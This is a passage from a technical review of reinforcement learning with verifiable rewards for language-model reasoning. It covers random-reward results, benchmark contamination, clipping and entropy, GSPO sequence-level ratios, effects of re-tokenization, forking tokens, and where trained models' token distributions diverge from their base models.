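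The accuracy results are weaker than they look. The runs with changed batch sizes made an eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change. The runs without clipping varied widely, and some still reached high accuracy. Shao and colleagues originally left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract revised in February 2026 they present clipping bias as the explanation.

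### Did the model already know the answers?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that random rewards helped Qwen recall problems it had seen before. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. Llama3.1-8B scored 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen's scores dropped to 0% and 2%.

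This is strong evidence that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's training data. To test whether the leak explains the gains, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems made of long expressions with random numbers. True rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged it.

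Wu and colleagues go too far in saying that this rules out the alternative, that Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit from noisy updates. Random arithmetic differs from competition problems in more than being new, and the model may have had no useful but underused habit there for training to amplify. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison because its competition problems were written after the models' release. In the original experiments, random rewards raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but all the substitute rewards changed accuracy on AIME 2025 by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Contamination fits this pattern well. It also fits with the code habit, since a model that has seen a problem solved in Python may recall the method along with the answer. Shao and colleagues noticed that the model stopped writing code when they retold familiar problems with a different story.

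Another problem is that the starting score can be misleadingly low. Wu and colleagues reproduced the gain on MATH-500, but much of it only brought the model back to the accuracy it already had without the official chat template, the standard text that marks questions and answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned the baselines in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing the papers' scores with official and standardized evaluations. If a model starts with a low score because of its prompt, almost any training that teaches it a workable format will look like an improvement in reasoning.

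*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. But it counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, so it partly assumes the explanation it sets out to support.

### Does clipping explain the gains?

Chen and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly the same settings and got almost the opposite result. Runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%.

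They also calculate that the ordinary terms of the objective are at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. The ratio alone doesn't establish this. With random rewards the ordinary terms are noise, which accumulates only with the square root of the number of updates, while a consistent bias accumulates in proportion to the number of updates. A bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would equal it after about $17^2\approx290$ updates, and 300 steps of eight updates each make 2,400. The real bias may be much smaller, since 17 is a lower bound and the corrections need not all point the same way.

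The training runs are better evidence. If models improve without clipping, clipping can't be necessary for the gain. But both teams saw large differences between unclipped runs, so we can't infer much from either result about what a typical run would do.

They do agree on how clipping changes the probabilities. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, which matches the earlier finding that sampled tokens became more probable only with clipping. A more concentrated distribution helps if the model's most probable answers are right. On harder AIME problems they are often wrong, and when the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those problems, its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement.

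Chen and colleagues offer a different account, in which stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose $n$ of $G$ responses are right. True rewards would give the right ones a combined advantage, before division by the standard deviation, of

$$n\Big(1-\frac{n}{G}\Big).$$

Replacing true rewards with random ones causes an average loss of $n(G-n)/G$, which equals the gain from true rewards. Both are 3 with 12 right answers out of 16, and 4 with eight. A stronger model loses less only because it had less to gain, and the average net gain is zero in both cases. This calculation can explain why accuracy fluctuates less when it starts high, but not why it would rise.

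The same paper disputes that contamination fully explains the accuracy gains, because a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also improved with random rewards. Without clipping, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. But the paper also notes that both the model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500, so this result tests whether the effect is specific to Qwen, but not whether it depends on leaked problems. The cause of the accuracy gains remains unsettled, though the effect of clipping on entropy is better established, at least for this model.

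### One ratio for the whole response

Clipping by token also means that some tokens in a response lose their gradient while others keep it, even though all of them share one reward. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, argue that the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward. Their method, GSPO, replaces the token ratios with a single ratio per response:

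$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

In GSPO, $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios in a response. Every token in the response gets the same weight, $s_iA_i$. GSPO clips either the whole response or none of it, so a rare token is no longer clipped individually.

Zheng and colleagues base their argument for the change on importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using samples from another. It weights each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions, and the estimate is reliable only over many samples. GRPO draws just one token at each position, so they argue that its token weights add noise instead of correcting for the difference between the distributions. The noise is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In a 30-billion-parameter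 Qwen3 model, about 10% of the parameter groups chosen for the same response changed after one update, and the token ratios fluctuated drastically.

Taking the root $1/T_i$ keeps a few tokens from dominating the ratio, but it also requires tiny clipping limits. GSPO set them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response doubles in probability and the rest stay the same. The ratio is then $2^{1/1000}=1.0007$, which is enough to clip all 1,000 tokens if the advantage is positive. In a 10,000-token response, the same change gives 1.00007 and clips nothing. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes both outcomes, because GSPO can discard tokens whose probabilities barely changed along with the others, and its average can hide a large local change.

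GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster from the same amount of computation. Its clipping may matter more than its weights. In an experiment with a GSPO variant, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weights but kept the clipping, and the learning curves with and without the weights mostly overlapped. This is expected with limits as narrow as GSPO's, because almost every unclipped weight is close to 1.

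### When token ratios are good enough

Five months later, the Qwen team gave a more favorable account of token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, start from the exact weight for a response, which is the product of its token ratios. If each ratio is $1+\delta_t$ with small $\delta_t$, then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t .$$

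Differentiating the right-hand side gives the token-level gradient, in which each token is weighted only by its own ratio. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the objective for whole responses. It neglects products such as $\delta_1\delta_2$, and a long response has many of them. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.01% more probable, the product of the ratios is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. If each becomes 0.1% more probable, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2.00. In practice, increases and decreases partly offset each other, but less drift is still enough to make the approximation inaccurate for longer responses.

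The approximation requires the model being trained to stay close to the one that generated the responses, which becomes harder with each further update on the same batch. It also requires the generation and training software to compute nearly the same probabilities. The two usually use different numerical routines, so even identical parameters can give slightly different probabilities.

Zheng and colleagues' experiments with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model support both conditions. They made the second one hard to meet by generating text with 8-bit numbers and training with 16-bit ones. With one update per batch, plain policy gradient was the most stable method, as long as the token ratios corrected for this mismatch. Without the correction, training soon collapsed. Dividing by response length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered final performance. With two or more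 updates per batch, training collapsed early without clipping, the same mechanism that skews updates under random rewards. It also collapsed early if the model didn't reuse the original choice of experts.

This seems to conflict with the argument for GSPO, which treats token ratios as a misuse of importance sampling. A weight from a single sample is noisy, but it can still be right on average. However, the token ratio doesn't correct for the updated model's different probability of reaching each position. That error is small if the two conditions hold and grows as they fail, so the better choice between token ratios and GSPO probably depends on how far the model drifts during training.

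### When the tokens themselves change

Every ratio so far compares two probabilities of the same token, but the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. In Qwen's vocabulary, "The" is one token, and "T" and "he" are tokens too. If the model samples "T" and "he", and the software passes only the text to the trainer, the trainer will encode it as "The" and use the same reward to adjust the probability of a token that the model never sampled.

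Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how sensitive an update is to this. From one saved model, they made an update on eight responses as sampled, and another on the same responses with some tokens split in two. They measured the distance between the two updates relative to their average length:

$$c=\frac{\lVert\Delta\theta_{\text{original}}-\Delta\theta_{\text{split}}\rVert}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert\Delta\theta_{\text{original}}\rVert+\lVert\Delta\theta_{\text{split}}\rVert\big)}$$

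For scale, they divided this distance by the distance between updates on two different batches. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was learning to add three-digit numbers, splitting one random token per response, or about one in 25, gave a ratio of 0.556, so the update moved more than half as far as it would have with entirely different responses. Splitting about a third of the tokens gave 0.945.

Rare tokens may be part of the reason. A model that normally writes "The" as one token gives "T" a low probability in that position, and improbable tokens have large gradients. The ratio also depended on which token the researchers split. It was 0.715 when they split the earliest possible token in each response and 0.433 when they split the latest. The optimizer accounts for some of the effect, but not most of it. For one random split, the ratio was still 0.426 when the researchers compared raw gradients instead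 of four steps of AdamW. These figures come from LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full model. Over a range of split fractions, training all the parameters lowered the average ratio from 0.764 to 0.511.

How a response is split into tokens changes the update even when the objective treats the response as a unit. Dong and Qin tried five objectives, with and without sequence-level ratios, and the split changed the update substantially under all of them. Weighting the tokens differently can't fix this in general. Suppose a model can write "aa", "ab", "ba" or "bb", and training rewards "ab". If each string is one token, the update lowers the logits of the other strings in proportion to their probabilities, so the logit of "ba" at 0.3 falls three times as far as that of "bb" at 0.1. If each letter is a token, the update changes the probabilities for the first letter and for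 the letter after "a", but not for the letter after "b", so the ratio of the probabilities of "ba" and "bb" stays the same. Only a weight of zero on the tokens makes the two results agree. The proof assumes a separate table of probabilities for each tokenization, so it does not carry over directly to a network with shared parameters.

A large change in one small update does not necessarily affect the outcome of training. The comparison between batches is also a lenient standard, since updates on two different batches of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.308. The researchers also trained 18 pairs of models on a fixed set of responses to school-level word problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model trained on the original tokens scored higher in 14 pairs. Its average lead across all 18 was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Their planned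 analysis excluded two pairs and showed a clear difference, but Dong and Qin point out that the exclusion rule favored the original tokens.

Such splits are also far rarer in practice. In an audit of four models, the researchers converted newly sampled responses to text and back into tokens. This changed at most 5.2% of responses, for Qwen2.5-0.5B on word problems, and at most 0.08% of tokens in any setting, or about one in 1,250. Most of the changes merged tokens the model had written separately, and only eight of the 274 altered stretches were splits. Training software can avoid the mismatch by keeping the sampled tokens instead of re-encoding the text.

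## Whether learning happens where the model is uncertain

In most positions of a response, the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that nearly all of RLVR's benefit comes from the minority of positions where several continuations are plausible.

That argument claims that uncertain positions can change more in an update because the gradients there are larger, that they do change more over a training run, and that they matter more because the choice of token there has more influence on whether the answer is right. Each claim needs its own evidence. A position can change a lot without affecting whether the answer is right, as when chance shifts the probabilities of two synonyms.

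### Forking tokens

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and computed the entropy at more than a million token positions. The entropy was below 0.01 at just over half of them. In a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.01 means that one has a probability of almost 0.999. Only a fifth of positions had an entropy above 0.672, which is about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

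The researchers call the tokens in this top fifth forking tokens. Words with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", which often start a new step or change the direction of the reasoning. Those with low average entropy were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas. But entropy is measured at each position, so the same word can be a forking token in one sentence but not in another.

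To test whether the distinction matters, the team changed the sampling temperature separately at forking positions and at all other positions. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher value spreads the probabilities out. Lowering it at the forking positions hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the forking positions improved accuracy, but raising it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense.

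The model therefore benefits from variety where it is uncertain. The nonsense also shows that positions where the model is confident strongly affect the answer. The model already gets most of these right, so RLVR has less to improve there.

### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The team then trained three Qwen3 base models with DAPO, first on all tokens and then on forking tokens only. For the second version, they ranked the tokens in each batch by entropy and discarded the gradients from the 80% with the lowest entropy. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

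| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Six benchmarks, all tokens | Six benchmarks, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

For the smallest model, the average gain was only half a point. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to benefit from the extra exploration, but three model sizes from one family are weak evidence for a trend. Training on forking tokens also made responses between 24% and 61% longer, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the smallest model's responses grew by 37% with almost no benefit.

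Llama-3.1-8B also did better when RLVR used only forking tokens. The model was so weak at first that the team had to fine-tune it on 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B before RLVR would work, and its AIME scores stayed low with either method. The researchers find this result less convincing.

Training Qwen3-8B on forking tokens alone was enough, but training it on only the other 80% of tokens gave accuracy well below that of ordinary DAPO.

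Leaving out the half of positions where the model is most confident removes very little from the update, which makes this result less surprising. For an advantage of 1, the average size of the push on the logits at a position is $2(1-\sum_v p_v^2)$, and the part in brackets never exceeds the entropy. Half of positions have entropy below 0.01, so their average push is below 0.02, compared with 0.96 where two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. It is harder to explain why leaving tokens out would improve the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that exploration is the reason, because entropy stayed higher when training used the top 20% of tokens by entropy than when it used 10%, 50% or all of them.

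The experiment controls which tokens supply gradients, but not which tokens' probabilities change. Yang and colleagues had found that an update on rare tokens alone also changes the probabilities of common tokens, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Wang and colleagues' result therefore can't show that the useful changes to the model occur at the forks.

### Larger pushes and larger changes

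Uncertain positions can change more in a single step. In a choice between A and B, the expected push on A's logit is $p_A\,p_B\,(Q_A-Q_B)$. Even if A always succeeds and B always fails, this is only 0.0099 when their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, compared with 0.25 when they are equally likely. Many small steps in the same direction can still overturn a confident choice.

Wang and colleagues found that entropy changed most at positions where it was initially high, and tended to rise there. They tracked Qwen3-14B through 1,360 steps of DAPO, measuring entropy on a fixed set of responses from the trained model. At the end, 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same as in the base model, compared with about 20% expected by chance. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* also found larger entropy changes at high-entropy tokens during the first 50 steps of training.

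However, change in entropy is an imperfect measure. If training changes two tokens' probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the other token becomes more likely but the entropy stays the same. Comparing the full next-token distributions before and after training would detect this change.

### How learning uses up entropy

Entropy often falls sharply during RLVR. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families without any measure to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

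They explain the fall with a covariance. Raising the logit of token $v$ by a small amount changes the entropy $H$ by $-p_v(\ln p_v+H)$ times that amount. Adding up the effects of all the logit changes $\Delta z_v$ gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_v p_v(\ln p_v+H)\,\Delta z_v=-\operatorname{Cov}(\ln p_v,\Delta z_v),$$

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the model's own distribution. Entropy falls if the logits that rise are mostly those of tokens that were already likely.

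Under the plain policy gradient, the expected logit change is proportional to $p_v(Q_v-V)$, where $V$ is the average success rate at the position and $Q_v-V$ is token $v$'s advantage. If likely tokens tend to have high advantages, entropy falls. Rewarding a good but unlikely token raises entropy.

In the earlier example, where A has probability 0.6 and is the better approach, the expected pushes of +0.096 and −0.096 give a predicted fall in entropy of 0.019. With a step size of 1, entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.650, slightly more than predicted because the prediction is exact only for infinitesimal steps. If the success rates are swapped so that B is better, the same step size raises entropy to 0.687. Entropy keeps rising until B is as likely as A, and then falls. Successful learning at a real fork therefore eventually lowers entropy, whichever option is better.

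Cui and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-7B by treating each complete response as a single choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout training, and its curve closely resembled the curve for the fall in entropy. They interpret the large early values as a sign that the model was well calibrated, meaning that the responses it favored were usually the better ones.

The theory, which treats logits as independent, predicts individual changes much less well. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* compared the covariance estimate with measured entropy changes in three models and found correlations between 0 and 0.05. The paper's own formula, which also treats logits as independent but works token by token and includes clipping, had a correlation of about 0.4.

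Clipping can also reverse the trend. In experiments with true rewards, *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the upper limit raises entropy and removing the lower limit reduces it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reported an entropy of 0.539 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with DAPO's upper limit of 0.28, compared with 0.018 for a limit of 0.2. The higher limit may be why the forks gained entropy in Wang and colleagues' DAPO run.

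A fall in entropy would be a serious problem if accuracy depended on having entropy left to lose. Cui and colleagues fitted accuracy $R$ with the curve

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

which puts a ceiling of $b-a$ on accuracy once entropy reaches zero. The curve fits well, but entropy falls and accuracy rises over the same steps, so a close fit doesn't show that one pays for the other. In *Revisiting Entropy*, accuracy kept rising in a run that held entropy near its starting value. The thirtyfold difference in entropy from loosening the upper limit came with almost no difference in average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, 45.0% at low entropy and 44.0% at high.

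*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) also found that training methods ranked differently by accuracy than by entropy. One method, GTPO, reduced entropy almost to zero early in training, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 71.0% of MATH-500, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

Preserving entropy can still help. Cui and colleagues restrained the updates of the tokens that contributed most to the covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), which documents their method in an open training library, average accuracy rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model. However, average entropy doesn't show whether a model is choosing between useful alternatives or interchangeable wordings.

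### A ceiling on what a token can reveal

Information theory links uncertainty to importance more directly. In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask how much the final outcome reveals about which token the model chose at a given position.

Let $s$ be the text so far, $X$ the next token and $R$ the outcome, right or wrong. The mutual information between $X$ and $R$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about the token from learning the outcome:

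$$I(X;R\mid s)=H(X\mid s)-H(X\mid s,R).$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary entropy at the position. The second is the average entropy that remains once the outcome is known, and it can't be negative. Therefore

$$I(X;R\mid s)\le H(X\mid s).$$

The two are equal only when the outcome, together with the earlier text, completely determines the token.

This information is closely related to what RLVR is trying to learn. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model chose token $v$, given that the response turned out right, is $p_vQ_v/V$. The difference from the original probability is

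$$\frac{p_vQ_v}{V}-p_v=\frac{p_v(Q_v-V)}{V},$$

which is the expected push on the logit divided by $V$. On average, the plain policy gradient therefore pushes the logits in proportion to the shift that hindsight recommends. Where the outcome says nothing about the token, there is nothing to learn from it.

Entropy is only a ceiling on this information, as three positions show.

| Position | Entropy | Information about the outcome |
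|---|---|---|
| A at 0.6 succeeds 50% of the time, B at 0.4 succeeds 10% | 0.673 | 0.095 |
| Synonyms at 0.6 and 0.4, both succeed 34% of the time | 0.673 | 0 |
| Correct digit at 0.99 always succeeds, wrong digit at 0.01 always fails | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The fork between A and B carries 14% of the information its entropy allows, and the choice between synonyms carries none. The digit has a twelfth of the synonyms' entropy but carries more information than they do, because the outcome reveals exactly which digit the model wrote. Ranking the three positions by entropy would put the synonyms level with the fork and the digit last.

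The bound also applies only to the average over outcomes. When the model writes the wrong digit, the failure raises the probability of that explanation from 0.01 to 1. The natural logarithm of this 100-fold increase is 4.6, about 80 times the position's entropy. So a rare error can deserve a lot of blame even where the model was confident.

He et al. write that entropy is "not an estimator of token credit itself". It sets only an upper limit on the average amount of information, so that amount can be small even when entropy is high.

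### Splitting tokens by reward and entropy

To see where that room is useful, the team divided tokens into four groups by whether the response was right or wrong and whether the token's entropy was above or below the average for all responses to the same problem. About a quarter of tokens had high entropy. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 120 steps per run, using only one group's gradients each time, and averaged the results of two runs.

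Training on the low-entropy tokens of correct responses took 5.5 times as many steps as training on the high-entropy tokens to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024. It also trailed by 12% on pass@32. In tests with up to 256 attempts per problem, the model trained on low-entropy tokens eventually fell behind even the untrained model. Rewarding choices that were already likely had collapsed its entropy, as the covariance formula would predict.

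Entropy made less difference in wrong responses. Penalizing either high-entropy or low-entropy tokens improved the model and preserved variety, though penalizing high-entropy tokens worked about 1.5 times as fast and gave higher accuracy.

The low-entropy groups contained about three times as many tokens, so a shortage of training data doesn't explain why they did worse. The size of the gap is uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and a 12% gap is at most about four of them. The runs lasted 120 steps, so the high-entropy run must have reached the matching accuracy within about 22 steps, which means the 5.5-fold difference describes an early stage of training.

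Training only on correct responses also removes the comparison with incorrect ones. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, that comparison cancelled much of the increase in probability for symbols and other template tokens. Most low-entropy tokens are template tokens, so they may be harmful when the model trains on them alone but nearly harmless in a complete GRPO update, where the rewards and penalties on them mostly cancel.

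### Where the outcome is decided

A direct test of whether uncertain positions matter more has to measure what happens after each possible next token. Zhao and colleagues defined a measure that does this, the forking value, which is the variance of $Q_v$ over the next token. The forking values along a response sum to $V(1-V)$ in expectation, where $V$ is now the success rate of the whole prompt.

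The proof follows the success rate as the response grows. It starts at $V$, moves up or down with each token, and ends at 1 or 0 when the outcome is certain. Call the change at token $t$ $\delta_t$. The changes add up to the difference between the final reward and the starting success rate:

$$\sum_t\delta_t=R-V.$$

Given the text so far, each change in the success rate averages zero, because the success rate is already the average over what might come next. Changes at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is $V(1-V)$, and the variance of each change, given the earlier text, is the forking value at that position.

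A three-token response is enough to check this. The model first chooses approach A or B, as before. After A, it takes one of two steps with equal probability, one of which leads to a 90% success rate and the other to 10%. After B, it chooses between two synonyms with equal probability, and the success rate stays at 10% either way. Finally, it writes the answer, which is correct with the probability set by the earlier choices.

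| Position | Entropy | Forking value | Chance of reaching it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach A or B | 0.673 | 0.0384 | 1 | 0.0384 |
| Step after A | 0.693 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.096 |
| Synonyms after B | 0.693 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Final answer | 0.325 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | | 0.2244 |

The sum of a response's forking values averages 0.2244 over responses, which matches the identity because the prompt's success rate is 0.34 and $0.34\times0.66=0.2244$. The identity fixes only this average, and the sum is 0.2884 for a response that starts with A and 0.1284 for one that starts with B. The final answer accounts for 40% of the total even though it has less than half the entropy of the synonyms, which contribute nothing.

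Zhao and colleagues also split the forking value into two factors:

$$\nu=C\kappa,\qquad C=1-\sum_v p_v^2.$$

$C$ is the probability that two independent draws of the next token differ, computed directly from the model's probabilities. $\kappa$ is half the average squared difference in success rate between two draws that differ. For the choice between A and B, $C$ is 0.48 and $\kappa$ is 0.08, so their product, the forking value, is 0.0384. For the synonyms, $C$ is 0.5 but $\kappa$ is zero, so the forking value is zero. Since $\kappa$ can't exceed one half and $C$ can't exceed the entropy, a position with very low entropy always has a very low forking value.

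Measuring $\kappa$ means continuing the response many times from different next tokens. The team did this for a sample of positions in responses by Qwen3-8B-Base, after ranking the tokens within each response by entropy. In correct responses, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for half the total forking value, and the top 20% accounted for 68%. In incorrect responses, the top 20% accounted for 63%.

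This is good evidence that uncertain positions matter more on average. In correct responses, a token in the most uncertain fifth had about 8.5 times the forking value of one outside it. But the other tokens held about a third of the total forking value, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forking tokens decide nearly everything.

The difference came mainly from $C$. Where the estimates were precise enough to judge, $\kappa$ was fairly flat except at the most uncertain 0.25% of positions (about two tokens per response), where it was about six times as large as at moderately uncertain ones. Most of the uncertain positions therefore matter more because the model takes different paths there more often. The consequences of doing so are usually no larger than elsewhere.

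### Choosing the top fifth

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the training on forking tokens, again with Qwen3-8B-Base. They ran Wang and colleagues' released code, then applied the same 20% rule in their own DAPO setup. One version ranked tokens across the whole batch, as Wang and colleagues had, and the other ranked them within each response. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three late checkpoints.

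| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, all tokens | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Top 20%, released code | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Top 20% of the batch | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Top 20% of each response | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |

With the same DAPO settings, ranking tokens by entropy across the batch did worse than using all tokens, while ranking them within each response did better on both AIME sets. Under a batch-wide ranking, a long, uncertain wrong response can keep most of its tokens, while a short, confident right response may lose all of its tokens. Data from He and colleagues suggest the same imbalance, since wrong responses contained more high-entropy tokens than right ones. Selecting by entropy across a batch therefore changes the balance between rewards and penalties as well as the kind of token in the update.

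Each row comes from a single training run. Across three orderings of the training problems, DAPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.7 points on MATH-500, which is larger than the gap between the two rankings there. On AIME 2025 the standard deviation was 3.2 points and the gap was 11.4, so the advantage of ranking within each response is more likely to be real on that test.

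## How token distributions differ after training

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several base models with their RLVR-trained versions on the same text to find where training had changed the predictions. At most positions, the next-token probabilities had barely changed. Where they had changed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was usually already near the top of the base model's ranking.

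### Scoring the same text twice

The researchers had the trained model write the response, then gave both models the same text up to each position and recorded each model's probabilities for the next token. If each model wrote its own response, the texts would soon diverge and leave no shared positions to compare.

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it, one trained with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe that constrains the model more tightly. Each model answered every AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problem 32 times. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 8.2% for the base model, 25.5% for the SimpleRL version and 44.8% for the DAPO version.

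To measure how far two distributions differ, the team used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. With $p$ for the base model's probabilities and $q$ for the trained model's, it is

$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_v p_v\ln\frac{p_v}{m_v}+\tfrac12\sum_v q_v\ln\frac{q_v}{m_v},\qquad m_v=\tfrac12(p_v+q_v).$$

The JS divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2\approx0.693$, when they have no tokens in common. Swapping the two models does not change it. In the earlier example, two tokens go from probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, which leaves entropy unchanged but gives a JS divergence of 0.020.

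Researchers use the log-probability difference, $\ln q_v-\ln p_v$, to see which token gained probability, because the JS divergence doesn't show this. The difference is positive if training made token $v$ more likely. In the example, it is +0.41 for one token and −0.41 for the other.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, from the same Alibaba team, plotted this difference for text written by the base model and by the trained model. Most values were near zero, but the trained model's text had a tail of positive values and the base model's text had a tail of negative ones. Entropy and divergence looked nearly the same in both texts, so the paper argues that these measures don't show the direction of the change.

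However, any two different models would produce tails like these. Averaged over the tokens that the trained model samples at a position, the log-probability difference is

$$\sum_v q_v\ln\frac{q_v}{p_v},$$

which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and can't be negative. Averaged over the base model's samples, it can't be positive. The tails therefore confirm that the models differ, and the useful information is which tokens are in them.

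### How few positions change

The JS divergence between the base and trained models' token distributions was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Most predictions stayed close to the base model's under DAPO even though it has no penalty for diverging from that model.

These percentages depend partly on how the team measured divergence. It generated text with top-p sampling at 0.7, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 0.7 and discards the rest. It also compared the distributions after this cut, so that the divergence would reflect only what each model could write. The cut can hide a large change or magnify a tiny one, as these two-token examples show.

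| Base model | Trained model | JS divergence, all tokens | JS divergence after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.69, 0.31 | 0.71, 0.29 | 0.0002 | 0.122 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.693 |

When both models assign the same token a probability of at least 0.7, the measured change is exactly zero. This must happen often, since Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B assigned nearly all the probability to one token at more than half of positions.

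The sampling cut therefore explains some of the sparsity, but not all of it. Meng and colleagues repeated the comparison with estimates of the full distributions, and separately with looser cuts of 0.8 and 0.9, and most positions still had near-zero divergence. The pattern also held for Qwen3-8B, for Mistral-Small-24B (a model from a different developer) and for graduate-level science questions.

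In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a simpler measure. They compared the most probable token under Qwen3-4B-Base and under a version trained with GRPO, and the two tokens differed at about 4% of positions. This measure does not depend on a cutoff, but it misses changes too small to alter which token is most probable.

### Openings, endings and context

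Average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. Meng and colleagues connect the early peak with high-level decisions about how to solve the problem, and the late rise with formatting the answer and deciding when to stop. Individual responses varied widely, with sharp changes scattered throughout.

The early peak may reflect style as well as strategy. The trained model in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' study consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem". Its 16 responses to a problem had 3.2 distinct openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model, which often started calculating immediately or continued the chat template. After the opening, the concentration was milder. In 38 correct responses that the two models wrote jointly, the first fifth of the text contained 26% of the replacements, compared with the 20%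 expected from an even spread.

The type of token does not reliably predict where changes occur. At high-divergence positions, Meng and colleagues often found function words, words associated with reasoning and some fragments of equations. Numerals and operators were more common where little had changed. But "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, even though nearly all its occurrences had low divergence. The change depends on the possible continuations at that point in the text, since the same word can be routine in one sentence but begin a different argument in another.

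### Reordering the likely tokens

To see what had changed, the researchers looked at positions with a JS divergence above 0.1. This threshold is fairly demanding. Without the top-p cut, two tokens that swap probabilities have to start at about 0.72 and 0.28 to reach it.

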